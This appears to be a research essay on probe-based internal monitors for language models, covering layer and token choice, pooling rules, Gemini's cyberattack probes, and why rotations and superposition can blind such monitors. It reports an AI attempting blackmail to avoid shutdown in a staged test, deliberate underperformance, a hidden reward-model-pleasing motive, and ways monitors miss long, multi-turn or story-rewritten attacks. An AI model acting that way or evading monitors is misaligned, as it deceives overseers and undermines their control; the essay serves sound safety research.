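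Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation with a hook and watches the output. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. Their probes recognised motives well in new texts. But when they pushed the activation along the direction of the probe for malice, by up to five times the distance between the two groups of training texts, the rating hardly moved. Pushing it ten to twenty times that distance stopped the model from giving a rating. Adding the difference between the groups' mean activations worked much better and changed the rating gradually. Pushes of the same length in random directions ruined the output, so the effect depended on the direction.

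An accurate probe can point in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. Malice raises the first by 10, but that number also varies by 5 for other reasons. Malice raises the second by only 0.1, but that number otherwise varies by just 0.01. A probe will rely almost entirely on the second number because it separates malicious from non-malicious activations far more cleanly, even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. The difference of means points almost entirely along the first. Wu and Shi similarly found that their probe's direction concentrated on numbers that varied little.

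*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the best layer for steering Llama-3.1-8B can come well before the best layer for detecting the same behaviour with a probe. This makes sense, because few layers remain to act on a change made late in the model. For deception and high stakes, logistic-regression probes detected best and differences of means steered best, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

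Failed interventions are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Since the model did respond to information about deployment when it was given as text, the small effect of steering may mean only that the steering used the wrong direction or the wrong layer.

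A monitor for dangerous requests can work even if the model doesn't use the signal the monitor reads. The signal only has to accompany such requests reliably, which tests on new data can check. McKenzie and colleagues' probes were useful without any causal evidence. An investigator needs causal evidence to claim that a model knew its answer was false, because a probe may have picked up the style of false answers, and a team needs it to prevent harmful behaviour by changing activations. Causal evidence is also valuable when further training might remove the signal from the activations. A model that doesn't use the signal can lose it without getting worse at anything, and the monitor will then stop working.

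### One layer or several

Reading several layers reduces the harm from choosing a poor one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that the signal for false statements spans a band of neighbouring layers and that the best layer varies by model and dataset. Its proposed method trains a probe on each of the layers that do best in cross-validation and averages the probes' scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six fixed layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and its simplest design fits a separate linear probe to each.

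How much averaging helps depends on how similar the probes' errors are. If *K* probes have equally large errors and any two have correlation *ρ*, averaging multiplies the variance of the error by

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*.

Averaging six probes whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduces the typical error by only about 4%, compared with about 24% at a correlation of 0.5. Probes on distant layers probably make less similar errors than probes on neighbouring layers, so it makes sense to space them out as long as each is reasonably good by itself.

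Joining all the layers into one long vector makes a probe more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, because the probe needs more weights. For an 80-layer model with a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, even a linear probe would need 655,360 weights. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all layers did about as well as one on a single layer at 80% of the depth, but a small neural network did worse with all layers than with that single layer.

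One well-tested layer is therefore a good default, since it needs only one hook and investigators have one probe to check. A second or third layer is worth adding if it catches more cases on fresh data, particularly if the monitor has to detect several properties that are easiest to read at different depths.

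## Choosing token positions and combining readings

A layer produces one vector for every token, so after choosing a layer, a designer must also decide which tokens to read and how to combine their scores into one. A chatbot has four obvious positions to read.

| Position | What the vector can draw on | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The whole request | Before the answer |
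| Start of the reply | The whole request, read at a marker that is the same in every conversation | Before the answer |
| Every token | Everything up to that token | Continuously |
| End of a turn | The request and the complete answer | After the user may have read the answer |

*Follow the Features* (2026) gives the usual argument for reading the last token. In a GPT-style model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of rules for choosing or combining token readings, includes the first token by analogy with older models in which attention ran in both directions. In a GPT-style model, the first token can draw only on itself, so if the software opens every text with the same marker, the first vector is identical for every text.

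The last token can draw on every token before it, but its vector doesn't have to keep all that information, because the model uses the vector mainly to predict what comes next. A dangerous sentence in the middle of a long document may be easy to detect at the sentence's own tokens but hard to detect thousands of tokens later.

The token position can also reveal the label. If a team reads harmful prompts at their last word and harmless ones at a closing question mark, the probe can score well by detecting punctuation. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the rule for selecting tokens before any training and applying it to both classes. Reading at the start of the reply helps because chat software inserts a fixed marker between the user's message and the model's reply. The probe reads the same token every time, so it cannot use the token's identity to infer the label.

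### Just before the reasoning

An experiment on evaluation awareness shows that the choice of token position can matter a lot, though even the best position may offer little. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. This is hard to study because researchers usually don't know when it has happened. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being evaluated. They used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they hold this belief. Further training then removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning.

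The model produced the sign far more often when the system prompt included a statement that this was an evaluation. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% of answers by default to 94.3% with that statement. With a statement that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison.

The researchers then read activations at 11 positions in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, always before the sign appeared. They tried ten linear probes and two other methods. The Jacobian Lens translates an activation into the words that it makes more likely. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training to answer questions about an activation. They built all three on the original model, which had never learned what § meant. Leaving aside one artefact in the BBH prompts, each method did best at the position just before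 the reasoning, with these AUROCs:

| Test prompts | Best linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real chatbot conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The medians make the methods look more consistent than they are. The probe's median of 0.661 is halfway between a fairly good score and a score near chance. Even the good scores should be treated with caution, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues also picked the best of ten probes and the best of 22 lens readouts on these same test prompts, so the figures are probably a little high.

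Deeper into the reasoning, the probes' scores on WildChat and Triggers fell to about chance, possibly because later vectors contain many details of the solution, whereas just before the reasoning the model has processed the whole prompt but has not started to work on it. The sign also captured only one kind of awareness. It tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. The experiment covers one model and one training recipe. Its results make the position just before the reasoning a sensible first choice, but none of these readings is reliable enough for a monitor.

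### From many scores to one

A monitor that reads every token needs a rule for combining its readings. In the formulas below, *s*ⱼ is the score that a linear probe gives to token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens. The last two rules first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which outputs a vector *y*ⱼ. They then use several heads, which are part of the probe, not the model. Each head *h* has a learned value vector *v*ₕ, and in the attention rule it also has a learned query vector *q*ₕ.

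| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | *s*ₙ |
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* |
| Maximum | max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) |
| Rolling mean | The largest value of (*s*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ) / *k* over all positions *t* |
| Moving average | The largest *e*ⱼ, where *e*₀ = 0 and *e*ⱼ = *α* *s*ⱼ + (1 − *α*) *e*ⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) ] |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ) |

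The rolling mean averages each run of *k* consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The moving average includes every token so far but gives each one less weight with every step. With *α* = 0.5, the newest token counts for a half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues' smoothed probe, which matched much larger classifiers, used this kind of average. The attention rule also computes a weighted average, but the probe learns how much weight to give each token. MultiMax uses each head's highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average.

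For a linear probe, averaging the scores across tokens gives the same result as scoring the average activation. This equivalence does not hold for the maximum. Some studies use "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value in each dimension, possibly from different tokens. A probe's score for the resulting vector generally differs from the highest score of any single token.

All these rules can also run while the model writes. The attention rule looks expensive at first, because each new token changes the weights of all the others. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that each head needs only two running numbers, the total weight *Z* and the current average *A*. When a token arrives with weight *z* = exp(*q*·*y*), the software updates them as follows:

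*Z* ← *Z* + *z*

*A* ← *A* + (*z*/*Z*)(*v*·*y* − *A*)

It can then discard the activation. An average can fall again when harmless text follows, but a maximum cannot, so a single high-scoring token keeps the score high for the rest of the conversation.

### Ten tokens in ten thousand

Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains ten consecutive tokens that score 5, while the other 9,990 score −1, and the monitor flags anything above 0. The mean is

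(10 × 5 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.994,

which is almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with nothing wrong in it. The maximum is 5. A rolling mean over ten tokens also reaches 5, but only because the suspicious tokens stand together. If they were far apart, the best window would contain one of them and score (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4.

The attention rule works well on short texts but badly on long ones. Suppose the probe gives each suspicious token *e*⁴, or about 55, times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the ten suspicious tokens have 86% of the total weight and the score is about 4.2. In the prompt of 10,000 tokens, the probe still gives each of them the higher weight, but there are so many ordinary tokens that the ten have only 5% of the total and the score is about −0.7.

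The maximum has the opposite weakness. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text of 100,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same threshold gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for the long text, the probe would need a per-token false-alarm rate of about one in ten million. Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbours share most of their context, so the true chance for the long text is probably below 63%. The chance still rises with length, and AI agent sessions can be far longer than 100,000 tokens.

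On short texts, no rule is best for every topic. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares rules for detecting environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for the other two. The paper suggests that environmental topics were the easiest to detect, so the last token held a good enough summary, while detecting the harder topics depended on a few strong signals.

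A probe can perform worse when it is trained with one rule and scored with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, and scoring by the maximum reading over all tokens lowered performance in every case. Averaging the readings improved performance slightly for sentiment, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The paper did not fit a direction on all the tokens, so the result doesn't show that the maximum is a bad rule for a probe trained to use it.

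### Learning which tokens and layers to use

A designer can also let training choose. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes that read every token at every layer. Their design works in two stages:

1. Within each layer, the probe combines the vectors of all tokens into one.
2. The probe combines these layer vectors into a single vector, which a linear classifier then scores.

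The study compared three ways of combining vectors, and each probe used the same one in both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or the largest value in each dimension. A scoring gate computes *s*ᵢ = tanh(*w*·*x*ᵢ) for each vector *x*ᵢ, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average. The third and largest design gives the probe its own small multi-head attention network and then pools the outputs.

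The main test used ToxicChat, a collection of prompts people had sent to a chatbot. The prompts are labeled for toxicity and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of toxic prompts the probe catches.

| Method | Trained weights | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 after training on other data |
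|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5% | 53.3% |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5% | 64.8% |
| Attention network | 35 million | 84.5% | 72.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3.2-3B, and the order was the same on two larger mixture-of-experts models. A separate classifier with 780 million weights, trained for this dataset, reached 82.2%. For the last column, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on a different safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested them on ToxicChat. All three lost 11 to 21 points. The attention network still scored slightly above the 70.8% reached by WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion weights.

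Learned selection clearly beat simple pooling here, but these comparisons don't show whether the gain came from the tokens or the layers, because both stages changed together. The scoring gate would probably do badly on long texts, because its tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than *e*² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. In the example above, the ten suspicious tokens could get at most 0.7% of the total weight.

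### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Long texts were the central problem when Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues tried to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because security professionals ask very similar questions for good reasons. The researchers read one fixed layer, halfway through the model, and monitored only the prompts.

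They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, mostly short prompts and none of them long. They used a validation set to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs for each design, since runs that start from different random numbers give different probes. The validation set contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. The test set was deliberately different. Its ordinary short prompts were all about programming, for instance, while those in the validation set were not. It also added several kinds of case:

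- long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories
- conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks
- known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. Because almost all real traffic is harmless, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on the harmless security questions.

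The results on long prompts closely follow the two worked examples.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax for use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
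| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and the attention rule worked on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. Rules based on the single worst place found the long attacks but raised many false alarms. The moving average also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security.

The researchers chose an attention probe with rolling means, which avoids both problems. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. Harmless text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and a single odd token has to outweigh its neighbours to trigger an alarm. The researchers trained this probe only on short data. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost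 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. It independently found rules similar to MultiMax. Its best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts. This is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short data alone, because the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. Kramár and colleagues don't think this contaminated the result much, citing the design's good scores on other data and another model.

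The selected probe was much weaker on two other kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain why the probe did worse than Flash on them. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

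The weighted test error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.64% for the selected probe, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. According to the text, the variant that uses rolling means in training and MultiMax afterwards beats all the language models, but its reported error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The published rates and weights also give different totals, about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. The separate error rates are therefore a better basis for choosing a design, though some seem to rest on few examples. All the rates for harmless conversations about security are multiples of 1 in 61, so the difference between two probes at 6.6% and 11.5% may be only three conversations.

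### Referring the uncertain cases

The researchers also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade that uses two thresholds. The cascade clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends those in between to the language model. This differs from a cascade in which the probe refers every suspicious case and never makes the final decision to block.

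With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer, the best setting referred about 8% of cases and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though one appendix gives the share as about 3%. The researchers also report a cascade that beats Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. This is probably a different setting, because the cost formula for cascades implies that it referred about 2% of cases, if those prompts were of average length.

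The improvement is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap, and they drew the curve of cost against error by trying different thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point may be partly due to luck. The probe and Flash could still plausibly complement each other, since the probe did better on known jailbreaks and Flash did better on attacks rewritten as stories. But a rewritten attack never reaches Flash if the probe gives it a confidently low score.

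The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare their designs with probes that read every layer, and that their main experiments cover only one kind of misuse. The error bars are too wide for them to recommend a single design, and their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. On public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, where training and test data were alike, the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs. The more elaborate rules therefore seem worth using mainly when real inputs are much longer than the training data. The work still informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

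### False alarms during an answer

The Gemini probes are also limited to reading prompts, and the researchers did not test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that do this for chemical and biological weapons. The paper reports that existing rules rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so the vocabulary of a harmless conversation between biologists can trigger an alarm.

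Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest results. During training, they also penalise the probe if its scores vary too much across the suspicious parts of a harmless conversation. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful ones, in relative terms, than a strong earlier probe of the same kind. The advantage was much smaller on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes test sets, where the texts are about a tenth as long and the best rival rule sometimes did slightly better.

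He and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the need for several windows to agree. Their formula doesn't quite enforce this, because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 windows, so one extreme score can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows by the same amount. The penalty during training may therefore explain more of the improvement. Choosing windows at least 16 tokens apart would require evidence from more than one place, but the probe might then miss a harmful request that takes up only one sentence.

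## Why a trained network has no fixed internal boundaries

Even a well-placed probe reads a vector that nobody designed to carry the property it detects. The argument that this limits every internal monitor has four steps:

1. An observation point is durable only if something fixes the meaning of the value there. For a system call, the kernel's published interface does so.
2. A network's design fixes the shapes of its vectors and the order of its operations, but not what the vectors contain.
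3. Training supplies the contents. It may spread one concept over many numbers and layers, pack several concepts into the same numbers, or give several parts the same function.
4. What a reading means is therefore an experimental finding, and it holds only for the conditions that someone has tested.

A reading without a specification can be useful and accurate today, as those from the better probes are, but nobody has committed to keeping it accurate. Training does not have to preserve what layer 31 of a Llama model contains.

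### Rotating the residual stream

It is possible to change every residual stream in a finished model without changing any of its outputs. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the method, which it credits to Ashkboos and colleagues. Let *Q* be a rotation matrix, so that *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity. Leaving out normalisation, an MLP takes a residual stream *x* and adds *W*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*x*) to it, where σ is a nonlinear function that works on each number separately. Now replace the stream and the weights as follows:

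*x*′ = *Qx*,  *W*′ᵢₙ = *W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ,  *W*′ₒᵤₜ = *QW*ₒᵤₜ.

Since *W*′ᵢₙ*x*′ = *W*ᵢₙ*Q*ᵀ*Qx* = *W*ᵢₙ*x*, the function σ receives the same numbers as before. The new output matrix then rotates the result to match the rotated stream:

*x*′ + *W*′ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*′ᵢₙ*x*′) = *Q*(*x* + *W*ₒᵤₜ σ(*W*ᵢₙ*x*)).

If the embedding, the attention matrices and the final output matrix get the same treatment, the model gives the same answers, apart from rounding.

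Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and a probe flags a request if the first is above 2. For a dangerous request, the stream is (3, 1), so the probe flags it. An MLP with a single unit reads the stream with weights (2, 1), gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and adds 7 × (0.1, 0.2) to the stream, which becomes (3.7, 2.4).

Rotating everything by 90 degrees turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The stream then starts as (−1, 3), the MLP's reading weights are (−1, 2) and its writing weights are (−0.2, 0.1). The MLP computes (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 7, as before, and the stream becomes (−2.4, 3.7), the old result turned by 90 degrees. But the probe now reads −1 instead of 3 and raises no alarm. The information is still there, and a probe rotated in the same way would read 3 again. Fixing the probe would require knowing about the rotation, which no test of the model's answers would reveal.

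The rotation changes the residual stream and what attention and the MLP add to it, but not the queries, keys, values, attention patterns, MLP activations or final scores. Other changes can still affect the MLP activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that one can reorder the units of an MLP, along with their weights, without changing what it computes. A monitor that reads unit 412 would then be reading a different unit.

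Normalisation limits the choice of rotations in some models. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by a measure of its length. *ARO* (2026) finds that, because rotation doesn't change lengths, the invariance is exact if all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream rotate together. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers. This treats the direction in which all the numbers are equal differently from the others, so only rotations that leave that direction unchanged work without further adjustments.

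Engineers have ordinary reasons to rotate a model. *QuaRot* (2024) does it to remove unusually large activations so that the model can run with 4-bit numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which examines how to tell whether one model derives from another, proves that a rotated copy gives the same outputs, so the change can generally go undetected.

Although the design permits rotated coordinates, training might still lead every model to the same ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, trained from different random starting points. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed another's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. McCann then ran the same text through both versions and computed the rotation that best matched their activations. With this correction, the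 autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance, almost as much as on the version it was trained on. The fitted rotations looked like random draws.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The features of autoencoders for two versions pointed in nearly the same directions, and the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best matches should reach only about 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same random numbers and training didn't move these directions far. The result also comes from a single independent researcher, who tested models with at most 70 million parameters and acknowledges that nobody has yet repeated the test on models with more than 10 billion.

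### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more concepts than there are dimensions, by directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in a tiny network that has to compress a list of concepts into fewer numbers and then restore the list. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the network computes

*x* = *Wf*,  *f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*),

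where *f* lists the strength of each concept, *x* is the compressed vector, *b* is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one of the arrangements that the tiny network learned, three concepts share two dimensions.

These concepts could have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is the dot product of its direction with *x*. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each concept lowers the readings for the other two by half its own strength.

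| Concepts present, each at strength 1 | Vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, ReLU removes the negative readings and the network restores the list perfectly. When A and B are both present, a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 misses both. When all three are present, the vector is the same as when none are, so no probe at this point could tell the two cases apart.

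Tighter packing can also cause false alarms. Suppose five concepts share two dimensions at 72-degree intervals, and the first and third are present. Their readings are only 0.19 each, but the reading for the second concept, which is absent, is 0.62.

Training can tolerate these errors because they are rare. If each of the three concepts occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. This rarity protects a monitor less, because an attacker can deliberately choose an unusual combination.

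Interference is probably much milder in a large model. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so 100 other concepts of equal strength would typically shift a reading by about a tenth of that strength. But the directions a network learns aren't random. Related topics, such as vaccine research and biological weapons, may well have similar directions, and a monitor most needs to separate these. A layer can also leave out a concept. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that, under some conditions, the same kind of toy network represents some concepts in overlapping directions and leaves out others. A low reading may therefore mean that the layer doesn't represent the concept, even if the concept is present in the text.

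### One concept in several places

Information about one subject can also be spread over several layers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. They used a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in words. Although it had been trained only on layer 24, it revealed six of the secret words, including "moon" and "flag", more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer.

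A general idea and its particular consequences can also be easiest to read at different depths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted hidden motive. It was meant to please the reward model that had scored its answers in training, and to do so by exploiting that model's known biases, such as a bias in favour of recipes that include chocolate. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias in general. Descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea, so an auditor who read only the later layer could have found those biases and missed the motive behind them.

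Networks can also have more than one part that can do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates for the removal of a single attention head. Suppose a head directly adds 3 points to the score of the next word. If replacing its output lowers the score by only 1 point, other parts of the network must have made up the remaining 2. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B and other models showed this self-repair. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head usually still made a small but noticeable difference.

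Self-repair can mislead the person choosing an observation point, because a researcher who removes a head and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the head does nothing. In normal use the model is intact, so self-repair doesn't hide a signal from a monitor. A monitor on one head could still miss a function when another part performs it, but the evidence for this is indirect. Both experiments deliberately damaged the network, and neither tested whether an attacker's prompt could shift a function from one part to another.

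### Sparse autoencoders and the search for natural parts

If sparse autoencoders always found the same features in a network, those features would be natural parts that a monitor could read, even though no designer had specified them.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether autoencoders trained on the same layer find the same features. They trained two on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its reading directions and its writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even when they compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

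The unshared features weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well where it would be active, but a second training run didn't produce it. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. It was also higher for an older type of autoencoder that penalises the total strength of the active features than for the newer type that allows only a fixed number of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

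They also cite the problems of feature splitting, where a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several more specific ones, and feature absorption, where a general feature is inactive because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Similarly, a feature that seems to detect weapons in general might miss a particular weapon. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though their test was not designed for the part of the network they studied.

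*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each feature, the chance that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording, but they tended to lie in the same regions of the activation space from run to run. Some of the network's structure therefore recurs across independent runs, although the directions of individual features within those regions may be arbitrary.

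Training a second autoencoder and keeping only the features that reappear would be sensible for monitors such as GateWatch, whose rules combine only a few features. This would protect the rules against features that arose by chance in one training run, though it would not show that the features' labels are accurate.

### The residual stream as a boundary

Despite the argument above, the residual stream does serve as a boundary if the monitor reads it for every token. The residual streams of all the tokens after a given layer, together with the weights, determine everything that the remaining layers compute for those tokens. The current token's stream alone isn't enough, because attention also draws on earlier tokens' streams.

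But this boundary guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the stream. The rotation example happens entirely within the residual stream, and the probe still fails. Some information is also present only in the sense that later layers can compute it. Suppose layer 40 holds the facts of a situation and layer 60 computes from them that lying would help. The stream at layer 40 determines that conclusion, but a simple probe there can't read it, because it would have to do the computation of the next twenty layers.

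The success of simple probes is a better objection. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe worked well on several kinds of text absent from its training data, which would be very unlikely if the network's training scattered concepts at random. Many properties evidently have a direction that stays useful across a range of inputs. This is compatible with the fourth step of the argument, because the researchers had to discover each direction and test its range. Outside that range, good scores can disappear, as they did when Google DeepMind's attention probe was used on long prompts. A probe therefore restores a boundary for one property, in one model, on the kinds of input tested.

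### The global workspace

Anthropic published a stronger challenge to the argument in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude models have developed a shared internal space for concepts they can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), also compares consciously accessible thoughts with the processing beneath them.

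The researchers found this space with the Jacobian lens, which works as follows:

1. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones.
2. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix *J* for the layer.
3. To read a new activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and, after normalisation, by the model's own output matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

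The lens solves the rotation problem. If someone rotates the model and recalculates *J*, the rotations cancel and the readings stay the same. This works because the final scores have a specified meaning, one number for each known token, and the lens traces that meaning back into the network.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. In successively higher layers, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", although none of these words was in the sentence. In another test, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then replaced that item in its activations with a different one. They split each concept's vector into the part that the lens's directions could express and the rest. The first part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but replacing it put the new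 item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

The space can also matter for safety. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" before the model had written anything, and it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The causal evidence here is better than most probes have. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

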